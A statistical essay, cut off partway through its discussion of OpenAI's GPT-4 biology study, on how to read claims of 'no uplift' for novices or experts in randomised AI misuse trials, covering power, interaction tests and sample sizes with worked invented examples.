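# Small trials and findings of no AI uplift for experts or novices

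## What a report of no uplift for a group can mean

An uplift trial measures how far access to an AI system changes what people can do. Researchers randomly assign participants to attempt a task either with the AI system (the treatment arm) or without it, usually with ordinary internet search (the control arm). The uplift is the difference in score or success rate between the two arms. Many of these trials concern misuse. They test whether a large language model (LLM, the kind of system behind ChatGPT) would help somebody make a biological or chemical weapon or break into a computer network, and participants attempt a harmless or simulated stand-in for the real task.

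"Uplift" has no settled meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists some competing uses. RAND, a US research organisation, counts any increase in human performance from AI access. The UK AI Safety Institute ties the word to harmful tasks by bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for differences between model versions. The word also suggests improvement, though an AI system can slow people down or mislead them. In what follows, uplift means the change in performance against a stated baseline, whether better or worse.

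Trial organisers often care about particular groups, because helping novices increases the number of people who can do harm, while helping experts makes already capable people more capable. Trial reports therefore tend to include a sentence about a group, such as "no uplift for novices" or "no difference between novices and experts". Such a sentence can mean any of four claims, which need quite different evidence. A reader who mistakes a weak claim for a strong one may conclude that a model is safe from a trial that was too small to show it.

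### A small trial, worked through

In a hypothetical trial, 50 novices and 50 experts attempt a task that graders score out of 100. Half of each group has AI access. Within each of the four resulting subgroups, scores have a standard deviation of 20 points.

| | Without AI | With AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| Experts | 60 | 74 | 14 |

The main effect is the average uplift over all participants, here 12 points. A subgroup effect is the uplift within one group, here 10 points for novices and 14 for experts. The interaction is the difference between those two uplifts, 4 points.

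Each of these figures would come out differently with another hundred people. The standard error measures how far an estimate typically is from the true value because of this variation. For the mean of a cell with 25 people, it is 20/√25 = 4 points. A subgroup's uplift is the difference between two such means, so its standard error is √(4² + 4²), about 5.7. The interaction combines four means, so its standard error is 8, twice that of the main effect (4) with the same participants. Testing an interaction therefore takes a much larger sample.

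The p-value is the probability of a result at least as far from zero as the observed one, if the true effect were zero and every other assumption of the analysis held. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) stresses the second condition, which shorter definitions omit. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is 0.05 or less. A 95% confidence interval is the range of effect sizes that a test at that threshold would not reject, roughly the estimate plus or minus two standard errors. If researchers repeated the procedure many times and its assumptions held, 95% of their intervals would contain the true value.

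| Effect | Estimate | Standard error | 95% confidence interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect | 12 | 4.0 | 4.2 to 19.8 | 0.003 |
| Experts' uplift | 14 | 5.7 | 2.9 to 25.1 | 0.01 |
| Novices' uplift | 10 | 5.7 | −1.1 to 21.1 | 0.08 |
| Interaction | 4 | 8.0 | −11.7 to 19.7 | 0.62 |

Power is the probability that a trial gives a significant result when an effect of a stated size exists. For novices, the invented trial has 94% power if the true uplift is 20 points, 42% if it is 10, and 14% if it is 5.

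Anyone who wants to say that two groups differ has to test the difference. The second table does not support the claim that AI helps experts but not novices, even though one p-value falls below 0.05 and the other does not. The two uplifts differ by 4 points, with a standard error of 8. Greenland and colleagues give the example of two imaginary trials with exactly the same observed effect, 3 units, but p-values of 0.13 and 0.003 because their standard errors are 2 and 1.

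### Four claims behind one sentence

"No uplift for novices" may mean only that *the novices' result was not significant*. A p-value above 0.05 is enough to support that claim, and the invented trial has one. Nearly any trial with a handful of participants would too, unless the AI system made a very large difference.

It may mean that *the interaction was not significant*, which is to say that the researchers tested the difference between the groups' uplifts and could not tell them apart. The invented trial fits this case too, with p = 0.62, but its interval for the difference runs from novices gaining about 12 points more than experts to experts gaining about 20 points more than novices. A non-significant interaction also doesn't suggest that novices gain nothing. If the main effect is significant, the result if anything suggests that novices do benefit, since the data show an average benefit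 and no clear sign that novices miss out on it.

A stronger reading is that *the novices' uplift lies below a limit*. To support this, the researchers must choose a margin, the smallest uplift that would matter, before they see the data, and the upper bound of the interval must fall below it. An equivalence test does this formally. The invented trial has an upper bound of 21 points, so it supports the claim that uplift is less than 25 points but not that it is less than 15.

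The remaining possibility is that *the two groups benefit about equally*. To support this claim, the whole interval for the interaction must fall within a margin on both sides of zero. If the largest gap one would ignore is 10 points, the interval must lie between −10 and 10, and −11.7 to 19.7 does not. Equal benefit is also not reassuring on its own, because an AI system could be helping both groups a great deal.

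The two claims about significance state that a trial failed to find something, so fewer participants or noisier scoring make them easier to reach. Those defects make it harder to establish a limit or equality, which are findings. Probably the quickest way to tell which kind of claim a report can justify is to ask whether a worse trial would have made the same conclusion easier to reach.

Real trials provide examples of each kind. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, followed 153 people with little laboratory experience through eight weeks of laboratory tasks. The main result was not significant, with 5.2% of the LLM arm and 6.6% of the internet arm completing the core sequence (p = 0.759). The interaction between LLM access and prior biology experience, tested on a single task, was also not significant (p = 0.27). They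 also fitted a model to all the tasks together after the fact, which gave an upper bound of a 2.62-fold increase in success on a typical task. This bound is a first step towards a claim that uplift is limited, but someone still has to judge whether a 2.62-fold increase is small enough to ignore.

An older cybersecurity study shows most clearly how an inconclusive result can be reported as negligible uplift. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) had 62 Meta employees, half of them offensive-security experts, attempt one hacking exercise without an LLM and then a different one with Llama 3 405B, a Meta model. Participants were not randomised into two arms, so practice and fatigue may have affected the results. The novices completed 39 phases with the model and 32 without, an increase of 22% (p = 0.34). The experts completed 6% fewer with the model (p = 0.75). In the main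 text, Wan and colleagues call the uplift for both groups "negligible". In their appendix, they write that "sound conclusions cannot be drawn" about whether the differences came from the model, chance or bias, and that the sample was smaller than they had wanted. The appendix is right, because calling the uplift "negligible" means claiming that it is below some limit, and a p-value of 0.34 cannot establish that.

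### Absence of evidence

Medical researchers faced this problem long before AI researchers did. The usual reference is *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995), a one-page note by two statisticians in the BMJ, a medical journal. They objected to calling a trial "negative" when it had found no significant difference. The word implies that the trial has shown there is no difference, when usually it has only failed to show that there is one.

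Their main example is a trial comparing two treatments for bleeding veins. The investigators calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but recruited only 100, which left a 5% chance of a significant result even if the difference they cared about was real. They found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, which is the strongest of the four claims above. Their evidence supported only the weakest, because the confidence interval allowed cure rates to differ by up to 20 percentage points.

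Several null results together do not prove that there is no effect either. Altman and Bland also cite 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack. Only five reached statistical significance, but the 24 trials together showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Doctors were slow to appreciate the treatment because most of the individual trials had looked like failures. Researchers have also been slow to heed Altman and Bland's warning. Alderson (2004) repeated it in a BMJ editorial with the same title as theirs, *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*. Altman and Bland (2004), in *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence*, replied that papers in the same issue had disregarded it.

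Taken literally, though, the slogan is too strong, because a trial that would very probably have detected an effect and did not is evidence against the effect. An essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky on Read the Sequences, a website of his writings on rationality, gives the general rule that failing to observe something is stronger evidence that its cause is absent when the cause was more likely to produce the observation. In a trial, that likelihood is the statistical power.

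The invented trial shows that one null result is good evidence against a large uplift but almost no evidence against a small one. If a reader initially thinks the novices' true uplift is equally likely to be zero or 20 points, and then learns only that the result was not significant, they should now put the probability of zero at about 94%. This is because a non-significant result would occur 95% of the time if the true uplift were zero, but only 6% of the time if it were 20 points. If the alternative is an uplift of 10 points instead, the same result raises the probability of zero from 50% to only 62%, and if the alternative is 5 points, to only 53%.

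The reader in that example knew only that the result was not significant. Once the estimate is available, power is the wrong thing to reason from. The novices' estimated uplift was 10 points, halfway between 0 and 20, so the data fit both values equally well even though the trial had 94% power to detect an uplift of 20. The confidence interval, from −1.1 to 21.1, includes both. Greenland and colleagues list as a common error the assumption that a null result from a high-powered test automatically favours "no effect" over the alternative. Power is useful for planning a trial and for interpreting a report that gives no interval.

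In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer objects to the general rule by pointing out that scientists who study the deep past draw conclusions from missing evidence even when they had little expectation of finding any. He thinks this is justified because the gap gives them a starting point for investigating auxiliary hypotheses, the background assumptions that connect the main hypothesis to what anyone could observe. Uplift researchers are better placed than palaeogeologists because they can calculate their chance of detection in advance, but that calculation also depends on auxiliary hypotheses. It assumes that participants used the AI system, that the control arm did not, and that the task was neither hopeless nor trivial for them. If one of these assumptions fails, the trial may lack assay sensitivity, the ability to detect an effect of the relevant size, even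 if the calculated chance of detection was high.

The choice of task matters at least as much as the choice of participants. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without LLM access on computer-based biology problems. Those with access were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which appeared in the same month, also studied novices, so a claim that LLMs do or do not help novices can only be right for a specified task.

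### Why the distinction matters more for misuse

In most research the investigator hopes for a significant result, and a small or careless trial tends to make one less likely, so the investigator has a reason to make the trial precise. In misuse research the null result is the reassuring one, and an imprecise trial is more likely to produce it when the model does provide uplift. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a study in which teams of two spent six hours writing fictitious plans for a biological or chemical attack. The study found "no significant uplift" from the model, and after consulting subject experts Meta judged the risk from release to be low. That judgement may well have been correct, but a non-significant result is not enough to establish it without a statement of how large an uplift the study could have missed.

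Other early trials had the same weakness. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to decide when a model gives too much help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It notes that RAND's study of attack planning used 15 teams across both conditions (p = 0.64), and that OpenAI's study of GPT-4 also used small participant pools.

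Incentives make this worse. Greenland and colleagues note that where funders have a stake in finding nothing, one should expect selection in favor of nonsignificant results, the opposite of the selection people usually worry about, and that some empirical studies support this. A developer that tests its own model before release has such a stake. It can affect the findings without anyone acting in bad faith, if no one is eager to pay for another hundred participants after a trial of the first hundred has found no uplift.

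*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a threshold of p < 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI, on the grounds that false positives set bad precedents in a young field. It also recommends reporting effect sizes, confidence intervals and graded descriptions of strength instead of a yes-or-no verdict, which lowers the risk that the stricter threshold leads readers to overlook real uplift. But a safety team that adopted the threshold and still gave yes-or-no verdicts would miss more real uplift. In the invented trial, the power to detect a 10-point uplift among novices would drop from 42% to 15%, and the experts' 14-point uplift would no longer be significant.

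Altman and Bland wrote in 1995 that it is usually reasonable to refuse a new treatment until there is positive evidence for it, but that where public health is at stake, one has to ask whether a lack of evidence justifies doing nothing. Their examples included pesticide residues in drinking water and the transmission of BSE from cows. For uplift trials, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) recommend in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, that a report should make clear what the experiment did and did not have the power to show, especially when limited resources have kept the sample small.

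## How many participants an interaction test needs

In the 100-person example above, the standard error was 4 points for the main effect and 8 for the interaction. The interaction's standard error is twice the main effect's in any trial with four equal cells. A trial can therefore be large enough to show that an AI system helps people on average but much too small to show which people it helps more. How much larger it needs to be depends on the size of the interaction, which researchers have to assume before the trial.

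In a slightly larger hypothetical trial, researchers recruit 60 experts and 60 novices and give half of each group access to an AI system, which makes four cells of 30 people. Scores again run from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 20 points within each cell.

### Why the standard error doubles

N is the total number of participants, and s is the standard deviation of scores within a cell. The mean score of n people has a variance (the square of its standard error) of s²/n. The variance of the difference between two independent means is the sum of their variances.

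The main effect compares everyone who had AI with everyone who did not. Each group has N/2 people, so the variance of the difference in means is s²/(N/2) + s²/(N/2) = 4s²/N, and the standard error is 2s/√N. In the invented trial, that is 40/√120, or 3.65 points.

The estimated uplift within one group is the difference between the means of two cells of N/4 people each. Its variance is 8s²/N, and its standard error is about 2.83s/√N, or 5.16 points.

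The interaction is the novices' uplift minus the experts' uplift. It combines all four cell means, each with a variance of s²/(N/4), so its variance is 16s²/N and its standard error is 4s/√N. In the invented trial that is 7.30 points, twice the standard error of the main effect.

The main effect is the average of the expert and novice uplifts, so its standard error is that of a single group's uplift divided by √2. The interaction is the difference between the same two uplifts, so its standard error is that of a single group's uplift multiplied by √2.

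The statistician Andrew Gelman derives this in a blog post, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018). The derivation assumes that scores vary equally in all four cells. In a follow-up, Gelman (2023) accepts that this is not exactly true but considers it a minor concern where individual results vary a lot.

### From standard errors to numbers of people

A test has 80% power at the usual 5% threshold when the true effect is 2.8 standard errors from zero. An estimate is significant once it is 1.96 standard errors from zero, and the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that for 80% of estimates to be significant. Multiplying each standard error by 2.8 therefore gives the minimum detectable effect.

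| | Standard error | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Main effect | 3.7 | 10.2 |
| Uplift within one group | 5.2 | 14.5 |
| Interaction | 7.3 | 20.5 |

An interaction of 20.5 points is very large. It is equivalent to AI access raising novices' scores by about 20 points and doing nothing for experts. The trial would have 28% power to detect a true interaction of 10 points and about 10% power to detect one of 5 points.

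The same formulas give the number of people a trial needs. For a main effect, N = (2.8 × 2s ÷ effect)², which is about 126 people for an effect of 10 points. For an interaction, N = (2.8 × 4s ÷ interaction)². Detecting an interaction thus takes (2 × main effect ÷ interaction)² times as many people as detecting the main effect. That is 4 times as many if the interaction is as large as the main effect, and 16 times as many if it is half as large. In the table below, the main effect is always 10 points, and only its split between the two groups changes.

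| Novices' uplift | Experts' uplift | Interaction | People needed for 80% power | Multiple of 126 | Power with 120 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 126 | 1 | 78% |
| 15 | 5 | 10 | 500 | 4 | 28% |
| 12.5 | 7.5 | 5 | 2,000 | 16 | 10% |
| 11 | 9 | 2 | 12,600 | 100 | 6% |

The third row, where the interaction is half the size of the main effect, gives the factor of 16 in Gelman's title. He thinks this is a sensible default because it describes a treatment whose effect varies but is "pretty stable", as his later post puts it. Under that assumption, a study with 80% power to detect its main effect has 10% power to detect the interaction.

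Medical researchers have reached the same numbers by simulation. In *Subgroup analyses in randomized trials*, Brookes, Whitely and colleagues (2004) simulated trials with 80% power for the overall effect. The interaction test detected an interaction the size of the overall effect 29% of the time, and they concluded that such an interaction needs a sample four times as large. In an earlier report, *Subgroup analyses in randomised controlled trials*, Brookes, Whitley and colleagues (2001) found that interactions below 20% of the overall effect need a sample at least 100 times as large. They warned that the "rule of four" then common among trial designers may not be enough, because small interactions are more likely in practice.

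Brookes and colleagues also simulated what happens when researchers skip the interaction test and test each group separately. The effect was significant in only one subgroup in 7% to 64% of simulations, depending on the features of the trial. Suppose AI access raises everyone's score by 10 points in the invented trial. Each group's test has about 49% power, so in about half of such trials the uplift would be significant in one group and not in the other, although the AI system helps both equally. Medical researchers have often compared subgroups without an interaction test. Reichmann, LaValley and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of misspecifying the distribution of a prognostic factor on power*, cite reviews in which the share of trials reporting a formal interaction test ranged from 6% to 43%.

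*Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* warns that a non-significant interaction test can give "a false sense of consistency". Under the conditions in the third row of the table, nine out of ten trials would miss the difference.

### Effects that disappear and effects that weaken

Uplift researchers will often run one trial that shows AI access helps novices, then a second to test whether it helps experts as much. They can easily underestimate how many participants the second trial needs, because the first row of the table seems to show that an uplift confined to novices requires no extra people.

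Simonsohn (2014), on the research methods blog Data Colada, calculated that if the new condition removes the effect completely, the second study needs twice as many people per cell to keep the power of the first. Because the second study has four cells instead of two, it needs four times as many people in total. If the new condition removes only 70% of the effect, the second study needs four times as many people per cell and eight times as many in total. If researchers keep the original cell size, power falls from 80% to 51% even when the effect disappears completely.

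This agrees with the first row of the table. The two look different because Simonsohn compares the interaction with the effect in one group, while the table compares it with the average effect over both. A trial of novices alone, with a true uplift of 20 points, needs about 32 people for 80% power. If experts gain nothing, detecting the difference between the groups takes 126 people, about four times as many. If experts gain 6 points, or 30% of the novices' uplift, it takes about 256.

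Simonsohn's example is a psychology experiment in which people rated cartoons as funnier while holding a pen in their teeth, which makes the face smile, than while holding it in their lips. The first study had 31 people per cell. The second tested whether the effect shrank when people held the pen only after seeing the cartoons, and it should have had at least 62 per cell but had 21. The interaction was not significant, and the experimenters treated that as support for their theory. Researchers still seem to make this mistake. *On Attenuated Interactions, Measurement Error, and Statistical Power* (2020) uses papers from a leading journal of social psychology to illustrate how researchers misjudge power when they expect a second factor to weaken an effect.

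*How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* (Sommet et al., 2023) sorts interactions into 12 types, by effect size and by whether the effect reverses, vanishes or weakens in the second group. *In Search of the Lost Interaction* (Schweizer and Köppel, 2025) reports the resulting sample sizes for typical effects in psychology: 256 people if the effect reverses, 1,024 if it vanishes and 5,575 if it weakens.

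The formula above gives almost exactly these figures if the typical effect is 0.35 standard deviations, which would be 7 points in the invented trial. The trial would need 256 people if the AI system raised novices' scores by 7 points and lowered experts' by 7. With the same gain for novices, it would need 1,024 people if the system had no effect on experts, and about 5,600 if it raised their scores by 4 points. Sommet and colleagues also examined 159 studies from influential psychology journals and estimated that their median power to detect an interaction of typical size was 18%.

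### Whether the answer depends on coding

*Is it really difficult to detect interactions?*, a tutorial from the MRC CBU, a brain-research unit in Cambridge, argues that interactions in a randomised experiment are as easy to detect as main effects, unless there is some special reason to expect otherwise. It simulates an experiment with 40 people in four equal groups, standardises both factors, and sets the regression coefficients for the two main effects and the interaction all to 1. Power is about 35% for each of the three.

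The simulation is correct. The disagreement comes from what it means for a main effect and an interaction to be "the same size", which depends on the numbers an analyst uses to code the groups. Standardising the variables in a balanced trial codes novices as −1 and experts as +1, and working without AI as −1 and with AI as +1. The coefficient for AI is then half the average uplift, and the interaction coefficient is a quarter of the difference between the two uplifts (experts' minus novices'). If the coefficients are equal, the interaction (the difference in uplift) is therefore twice as large as the main effect (the average uplift).

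That is the first row of the table, where novices gain 20 points and experts gain nothing. With −1 and +1, both coefficients are 5 points in size, with standard errors of 1.8. With −0.5 and +0.5, which Gelman uses, the coefficients are 10 and 20 and the standard errors are 3.65 and 7.30. The p-values are the same either way, so recoding adds no power. The tutorial's result holds for an interaction large enough that testing it requires no extra participants.

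The word "half" is ambiguous in the same way. Baranger (2019), in *Interaction analyses*, measures effects as correlations and finds that an interaction half the size of the main effect (0.125 compared with 0.25) needs a sample about 4 times as large, whereas Gelman's figure is 16 times. In a balanced trial, an interaction with half the main effect's correlation equals the main effect in points, which is the second row of the table. Anyone planning an uplift trial can avoid the confusion by writing down the average score they expect in each of the four cells and calculating the sample size from those.

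Analysts in medicine and economics usually code the two groups as 0 and 1. The coefficient labelled "AI access" is then the uplift in the group coded 0, not the average uplift. Its standard error in the invented trial is 5.2 points instead of 3.7, so the interaction's standard error is only 1.4 times as large. Such tables are easy to misread. A commenter on Gelman's 2023 post describes a paper on hospital safety in which the coefficient for leadership was about +1 and the interaction with hospital size about −1. The paper concluded that leadership mattered everywhere and mattered more in small hospitals. But small hospitals were coded 0, so the estimated effect in large hospitals was the sum of the two coefficients, which is about zero.

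A better objection is to the assumed size of the interaction. Schweizer and Köppel point out that interactions are not inherently small, and that discussions of power have often considered only those that weaken an effect. Interactions that reverse an effect are much easier to detect. Gelman doesn't dispute this, and says his figure of 16 follows from one set of assumptions. Uplift trials could well have large interactions, for instance if the AI system mostly tells people things that experts already know. They could also have small ones, if novices and experts save time in the same way. I don't think anyone can settle in general which to expect.

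The objection does not affect the standard error. If researchers plan for precision instead of significance, they don't need to assume a true size for the interaction. In the invented setting, they need about 246 people to estimate the main effect to within 5 points either way, with 95% confidence, and about 983 to estimate the interaction equally precisely. This factor of 4 holds whatever the true size of the interaction. The further factor of 4 in Gelman's rule comes from assuming that the interaction is half the size of the main effect.

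If researchers do plan for significance, they should base the interaction's size on what difference between groups would matter. *Methodological criteria for the assessment of moderators in systematic reviews* recommends fixing that size in advance and recommends against calculating power from the effect a study observed. Such a calculation only restates the p-value. A result at the 5% threshold always gives about 50% power, so every non-significant result looks underpowered, however large the trial was.

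### What makes power worse

The calculations so far have used favorable conditions for the invented trial, with equal groups, a continuous score and no errors in recording who is an expert.

Experts are usually harder to recruit than novices. Reichmann and colleagues derive the variance of the interaction as 4s²/(p(1 − p)N), where p is the share of participants in one group. The variance is smallest when p is one half. The minimum detectable interaction in the invented trial rises from 20.5 to 25.6 points with 24 experts and 96 novices, and to 34 points with 12 experts and 108 novices. Keeping the original power would take 1.56 times as many people in the first case and 2.8 times as many in the second.

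Recruiting more novices helps very little. The estimate of uplift among 12 experts has a standard error of 11.5 points on its own, so even with unlimited novices, the minimum detectable interaction would fall only from 34 points to 32.

Reichmann and colleagues also simulated trials in which the group sizes were more unequal than planned, and compared some remedies. Setting a quota for each group before recruitment kept power at 80%. Enlarging the sample after checking the data halfway through raised power, but not always to 80%. Quotas force researchers to turn volunteers away and can make the sample less representative. These are probably minor drawbacks in an uplift trial, where the participants seldom represent a defined population anyway.

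Interactions are also hard to estimate when few participants succeed. Suppose only 3 of the 30 people in each cell pass. Researchers would naturally estimate how many times more likely people are to pass with AI access, then compare that multiple between novices and experts. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two multiples would run from about 0.12 to 8.6, so AI access could be multiplying novices' chances eight times as much as experts', or the reverse. If 15 of the 30 passed in each cell, the interval would run from 0.49 to 2.05.

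*Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* (White and Elbourne, 2005) examines a medical trial that had the same difficulty, with 629 participants but only 46 operations. The trial tested ultrasound scans for infants with suspected hip problems. Scanned infants had 0.60 times the risk of an operation where doctors had strongly suspected a problem, and 1.03 times the risk where suspicion was moderate. The interaction test gave p = 0.35. The ratio between the two effects, calculated from the counts, was 0.58, with an interval from about 0.18 to 1.8, which is compatible with scans working far better in either group.

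With pass-or-fail outcomes, the result of an interaction test can also depend on whether it compares ratios or differences between rates. In the same trial, the rate of a more common outcome, any hip treatment, fell from 97% to 68% under strong suspicion and from 32% to 28% under moderate suspicion. White and Elbourne found no significant interaction when they compared the ratios of these rates (p = 0.14), but a highly significant one when they compared the differences (p < 0.001). Both tests were valid, but they addressed different hypotheses.

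The equivalent for uplift would be an AI system that raised novices' pass rate from 10% to 20% and experts' from 40% to 50%. Both groups gain 10 percentage points, so there is no interaction on the absolute scale. There is one on the relative scale, because the novices' pass rate doubles while the experts' rises by a quarter. White and Elbourne advise choosing, before seeing the data, the scale on which the effect seems most likely to be similar across groups.

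A score from 0 to 100 only partly avoids this problem. If experts without AI already score 90, they can gain at most 10 points, so a system that helps both groups equally will appear to help novices more. Domingue et al. (2022) show that ordinary regressions can give biased interaction estimates and too many false positives when the outcome measure does not fit the model's assumptions. Adding participants would make the interaction estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

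Job titles and years of study are rough guides to whether someone can do a given task, so participants can be mislabelled. If 20% of the people labelled expert are really novices at the task, and 20% of those labelled novice are really experts, the measured difference between the groups' uplifts shrinks to 60% of its true value. A true interaction of 20 points appears as 12, and the invented trial's power to detect it falls from 78% to 38%. Restoring the power would take nearly three times as many participants. Mislabelling does not affect the estimate of the main effect, which does not use the labels.

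MRC CBU finds the same pattern with continuous measures. An interaction term is the product of two variables, so their measurement errors compound and reduce power more for the interaction than for the main effects. Its simulations also show that interactions lose more power when the variables cover a narrow range. Uplift researchers who recruit first-year students as novices and final-year students as experts may have this problem, since these groups differ less than actual novices and experts do.

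### Getting more from the same participants

Expert time is expensive, so it is worth trying all the alternatives before recruiting another thousand people. Most of them reduce the variation in scores that has nothing to do with AI. The figures below are calculated for the 120-person trial and depend on correlations that researchers would have to estimate from a pilot.

| Change to the trial | Assumption | Minimum detectable interaction |
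|---|---|---|
| None | | 20.5 |
| Adjust for a baseline test | Baseline and final scores correlate at 0.7 within a cell | 14.6 |
| Average four tasks per person | Scores on any two tasks correlate at 0.3 within a cell | 14.1 |
| Each person does one task with AI and one without | The two scores correlate at 0.5 | 10.2 |

A baseline test measures people's ability on a similar task before anyone has AI access. If its correlation with the final score is 0.7, it accounts for about half the variance within a cell, and adjusting for it helps about as much as doubling the sample. Averaging several tasks reduces the effect of luck on each person's score, but the gain levels off because people who are good at one task tend to be good at the others. In the example, even an unlimited number of tasks would reduce the minimum detectable interaction only to 11.2.

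The most powerful change is to have everybody work both with and without AI, so that each person is their own comparison. The interaction estimate then becomes as precise as the main effect estimate was in the original trial. Simulations by MRC CBU confirm that an interaction benefits from repeated measurements even if only one of its two factors varies within a person. That is the case here, because nobody can be both a novice and an expert. Sommet and colleagues put the gain in power from such mixed designs at 75%.

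The drawback is that people learn from the first task and tire before the second, so researchers have to randomise which task comes first and which is done with AI. In the hacking study by Wan and colleagues, however, everyone worked without the model first. Some learning is also impossible to undo, since a participant who has read an AI system's explanation of a technique will still know it when they work without one.

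Graded outcomes help wherever success is rare. If scores follow a bell curve and the effect is modest, a trial that only records whether people score above the median needs about 1.6 times as many participants as one that uses the full scores. If the pass mark is higher and only one person in ten passes, the trial needs 2.9 times as many, and if one in twenty passes, it needs 4.5 times as many. But the graded score has to measure something that matters. If partial credit goes mostly to easy early steps, the trial will precisely estimate how much AI helps with those steps, but not with the whole task.

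If researchers split a continuous measure of expertise, such as a test score, at the median into "novices" and "experts", they again need about 1.6 times as many participants as they would using the scores themselves. This assumes that expertise follows a bell curve and that uplift changes linearly with it. If only complete beginners benefit, a straight line will fit badly. If participants come from two distinct populations, with few people in between, splitting them into two groups increases the number needed much less.

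Researchers can also gain power by committing to a narrower hypothesis. Sommet and colleagues find a gain of 21% from one-tailed tests, which look for a difference in only one direction. In the invented trial, a one-tailed test would raise power for a 10-point interaction from 28% to 39%. Where theory predicts that an effect vanishes in one group, a test for that exact pattern gains 62%. Researchers must preregister these choices, or record them before the trial. But a team that tests only whether novices benefit more than experts can't test whether experts benefit more, which may be more worrying for misuse.

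Finally, researchers can borrow data from earlier studies. In simulations, *Robust estimation of heterogeneous treatment effects in randomized trials leveraging external data* (2025) combined trials with data from 1,000 outside participants who were not fully comparable with the trial's own. Two of the methods tested raised the power to detect a difference between groups by about 10 to 20 percentage points, without the extra false positives that came from simply pooling all the data. Earlier uplift trials might supply such data if they used the same tasks and scoring, which they rarely do now.

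All of these gains have limits. With the within-person design in the table, a 5-point interaction would still need about 500 people.

### Why small trials exaggerate the interactions they find

If the effect is real, a trial with 10% power still gives a significant result one time in ten, but the estimated effect in those cases will be badly wrong.

In the invented trial, an estimated interaction has to reach 14.3 points, or 1.96 times its standard error, to be significant. If the true interaction is 5 points, every significant estimate is at least 2.8 times the true size. Those in the right direction average about 18 points. About one significant result in 25 is in the wrong direction, so that the group that benefits less appears to benefit much more. When Gelman simulated a million results, the significant ones also averaged more than three times the true effect.

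A significant estimate from a trial of this size is also a poor guide to the size of the true interaction. When the true interaction is 5, 10 or 20 points, significant estimates in the right direction average about 18, 19 and 23 points. A reader who sees only "novices gained 19 points more than experts (p < 0.05)" can hardly tell these cases apart. The confidence interval shows the uncertainty better, running from about 5 to 33 points for an estimate of 19.

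Some significant interactions will be false positives. Schweizer and Köppel recommend considering the probability that a claimed effect is true, which depends on power and on how plausible the effect was beforehand. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 trials like the invented one have a true interaction of 5 points and the other 800 have none. About 20 of the 200 and 40 of the 800 will produce a significant interaction, so about two thirds of the significant interactions will be false. With 80% power, 160 would be true and 40 false.

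Replication results are consistent with this. Schweizer and Köppel cite an analysis of four replication projects in psychology and economics, in which 8 of 41 interactions replicated, compared with 48 of 90 other effects. Low power is one possible reason. Another is that researchers who find no main effect search subgroups until they find an effect. Simonsohn suspects that this is the most common reason so many published interaction studies "worked".

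Analysts of uplift trials can search for a significant interaction in many ways, because they can divide participants by degree, laboratory experience, familiarity with chatbots or score on a screening test. If an analyst tries ten unrelated divisions and none makes any real difference, the chance that at least one interaction will be significant is still 40%. Preregistering a single definition of expertise removes the risk that comes from trying several, but not the exaggeration, which comes from the sample size.

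## Comparing experts with students when neither result is significant

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024) reports a trial with almost the same layout as the invented ones above. In it, 50 biology experts and 50 students looked for information about biological threats, half of each group with GPT-4 and half without. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the results are weak evidence about anything people use today. The study is still a good case to work through because many readers have compared the experts with the students, and the published figures support hardly any of those comparisons.

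### What OpenAI measured

The experts had PhDs and professional laboratory experience, while the students had taken at least one university-level biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned 25 people in each group to use only the internet and the other 25 to use the internet and GPT-4. Everyone attempted five tasks, one for each stage of creating a threat, in random order during a supervised session of up to five hours. Only two of the 100 participants ran out of time.

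Gryphon Scientific, a firm with biosecurity specialists, wrote the tasks and the scoring rubrics. One of its experts scored each answer without knowing whether the participant had used the model, a second expert confirmed the score, and an automated grader checked it again. Each answer received a score from 1 to 10 for accuracy, which measured whether it included every key step, and another for completeness, which measured whether it included the details needed to carry out those steps.

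| Average uplift | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

None of these uplifts was significant after correcting for multiple tests. OpenAI also measured innovation, time taken and how difficult participants found the tasks, and saw no clear benefit on any of them. Its headline finding was that GPT-4 gives "at most a mild uplift", but it went further in the discussion, suggesting that the model may help experts find information about biological threats.

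The completeness figures add less evidence than they seem to, because they come from the same people and the same answers as the accuracy figures. OpenAI also points out that language models write at length, while someone searching the internet may find a detail and not bother to record it.

The accuracy scale was also unusual in that a participant who missed an early step received no points for the more advanced steps that followed. Walsh (2024) points out in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that someone who made one early mistake and got everything else right would score about the same as someone who got nothing right. This scoring may well be fair, since an early mistake would ruin the real task, but it spreads out the scores of people with similar knowledge, which makes every comparison less precise.

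### The comparison between the groups

The experts' uplift in accuracy was 0.63 points larger than the students'. Whether that gap could easily be chance depends on its standard error. With 25 people per cell, the standard error is 0.28s for each group's uplift and 0.4s for the gap between them, where s is the standard deviation of participants' average accuracy within a cell.

OpenAI's text doesn't give s, so the calculations here use an assumed value of 1.5 points. The table shows how the 95% confidence intervals change if s is 1 or 2 instead. OpenAI offers its raw data for download, and anyone who relies on these intervals should replace the assumed value with the real one.

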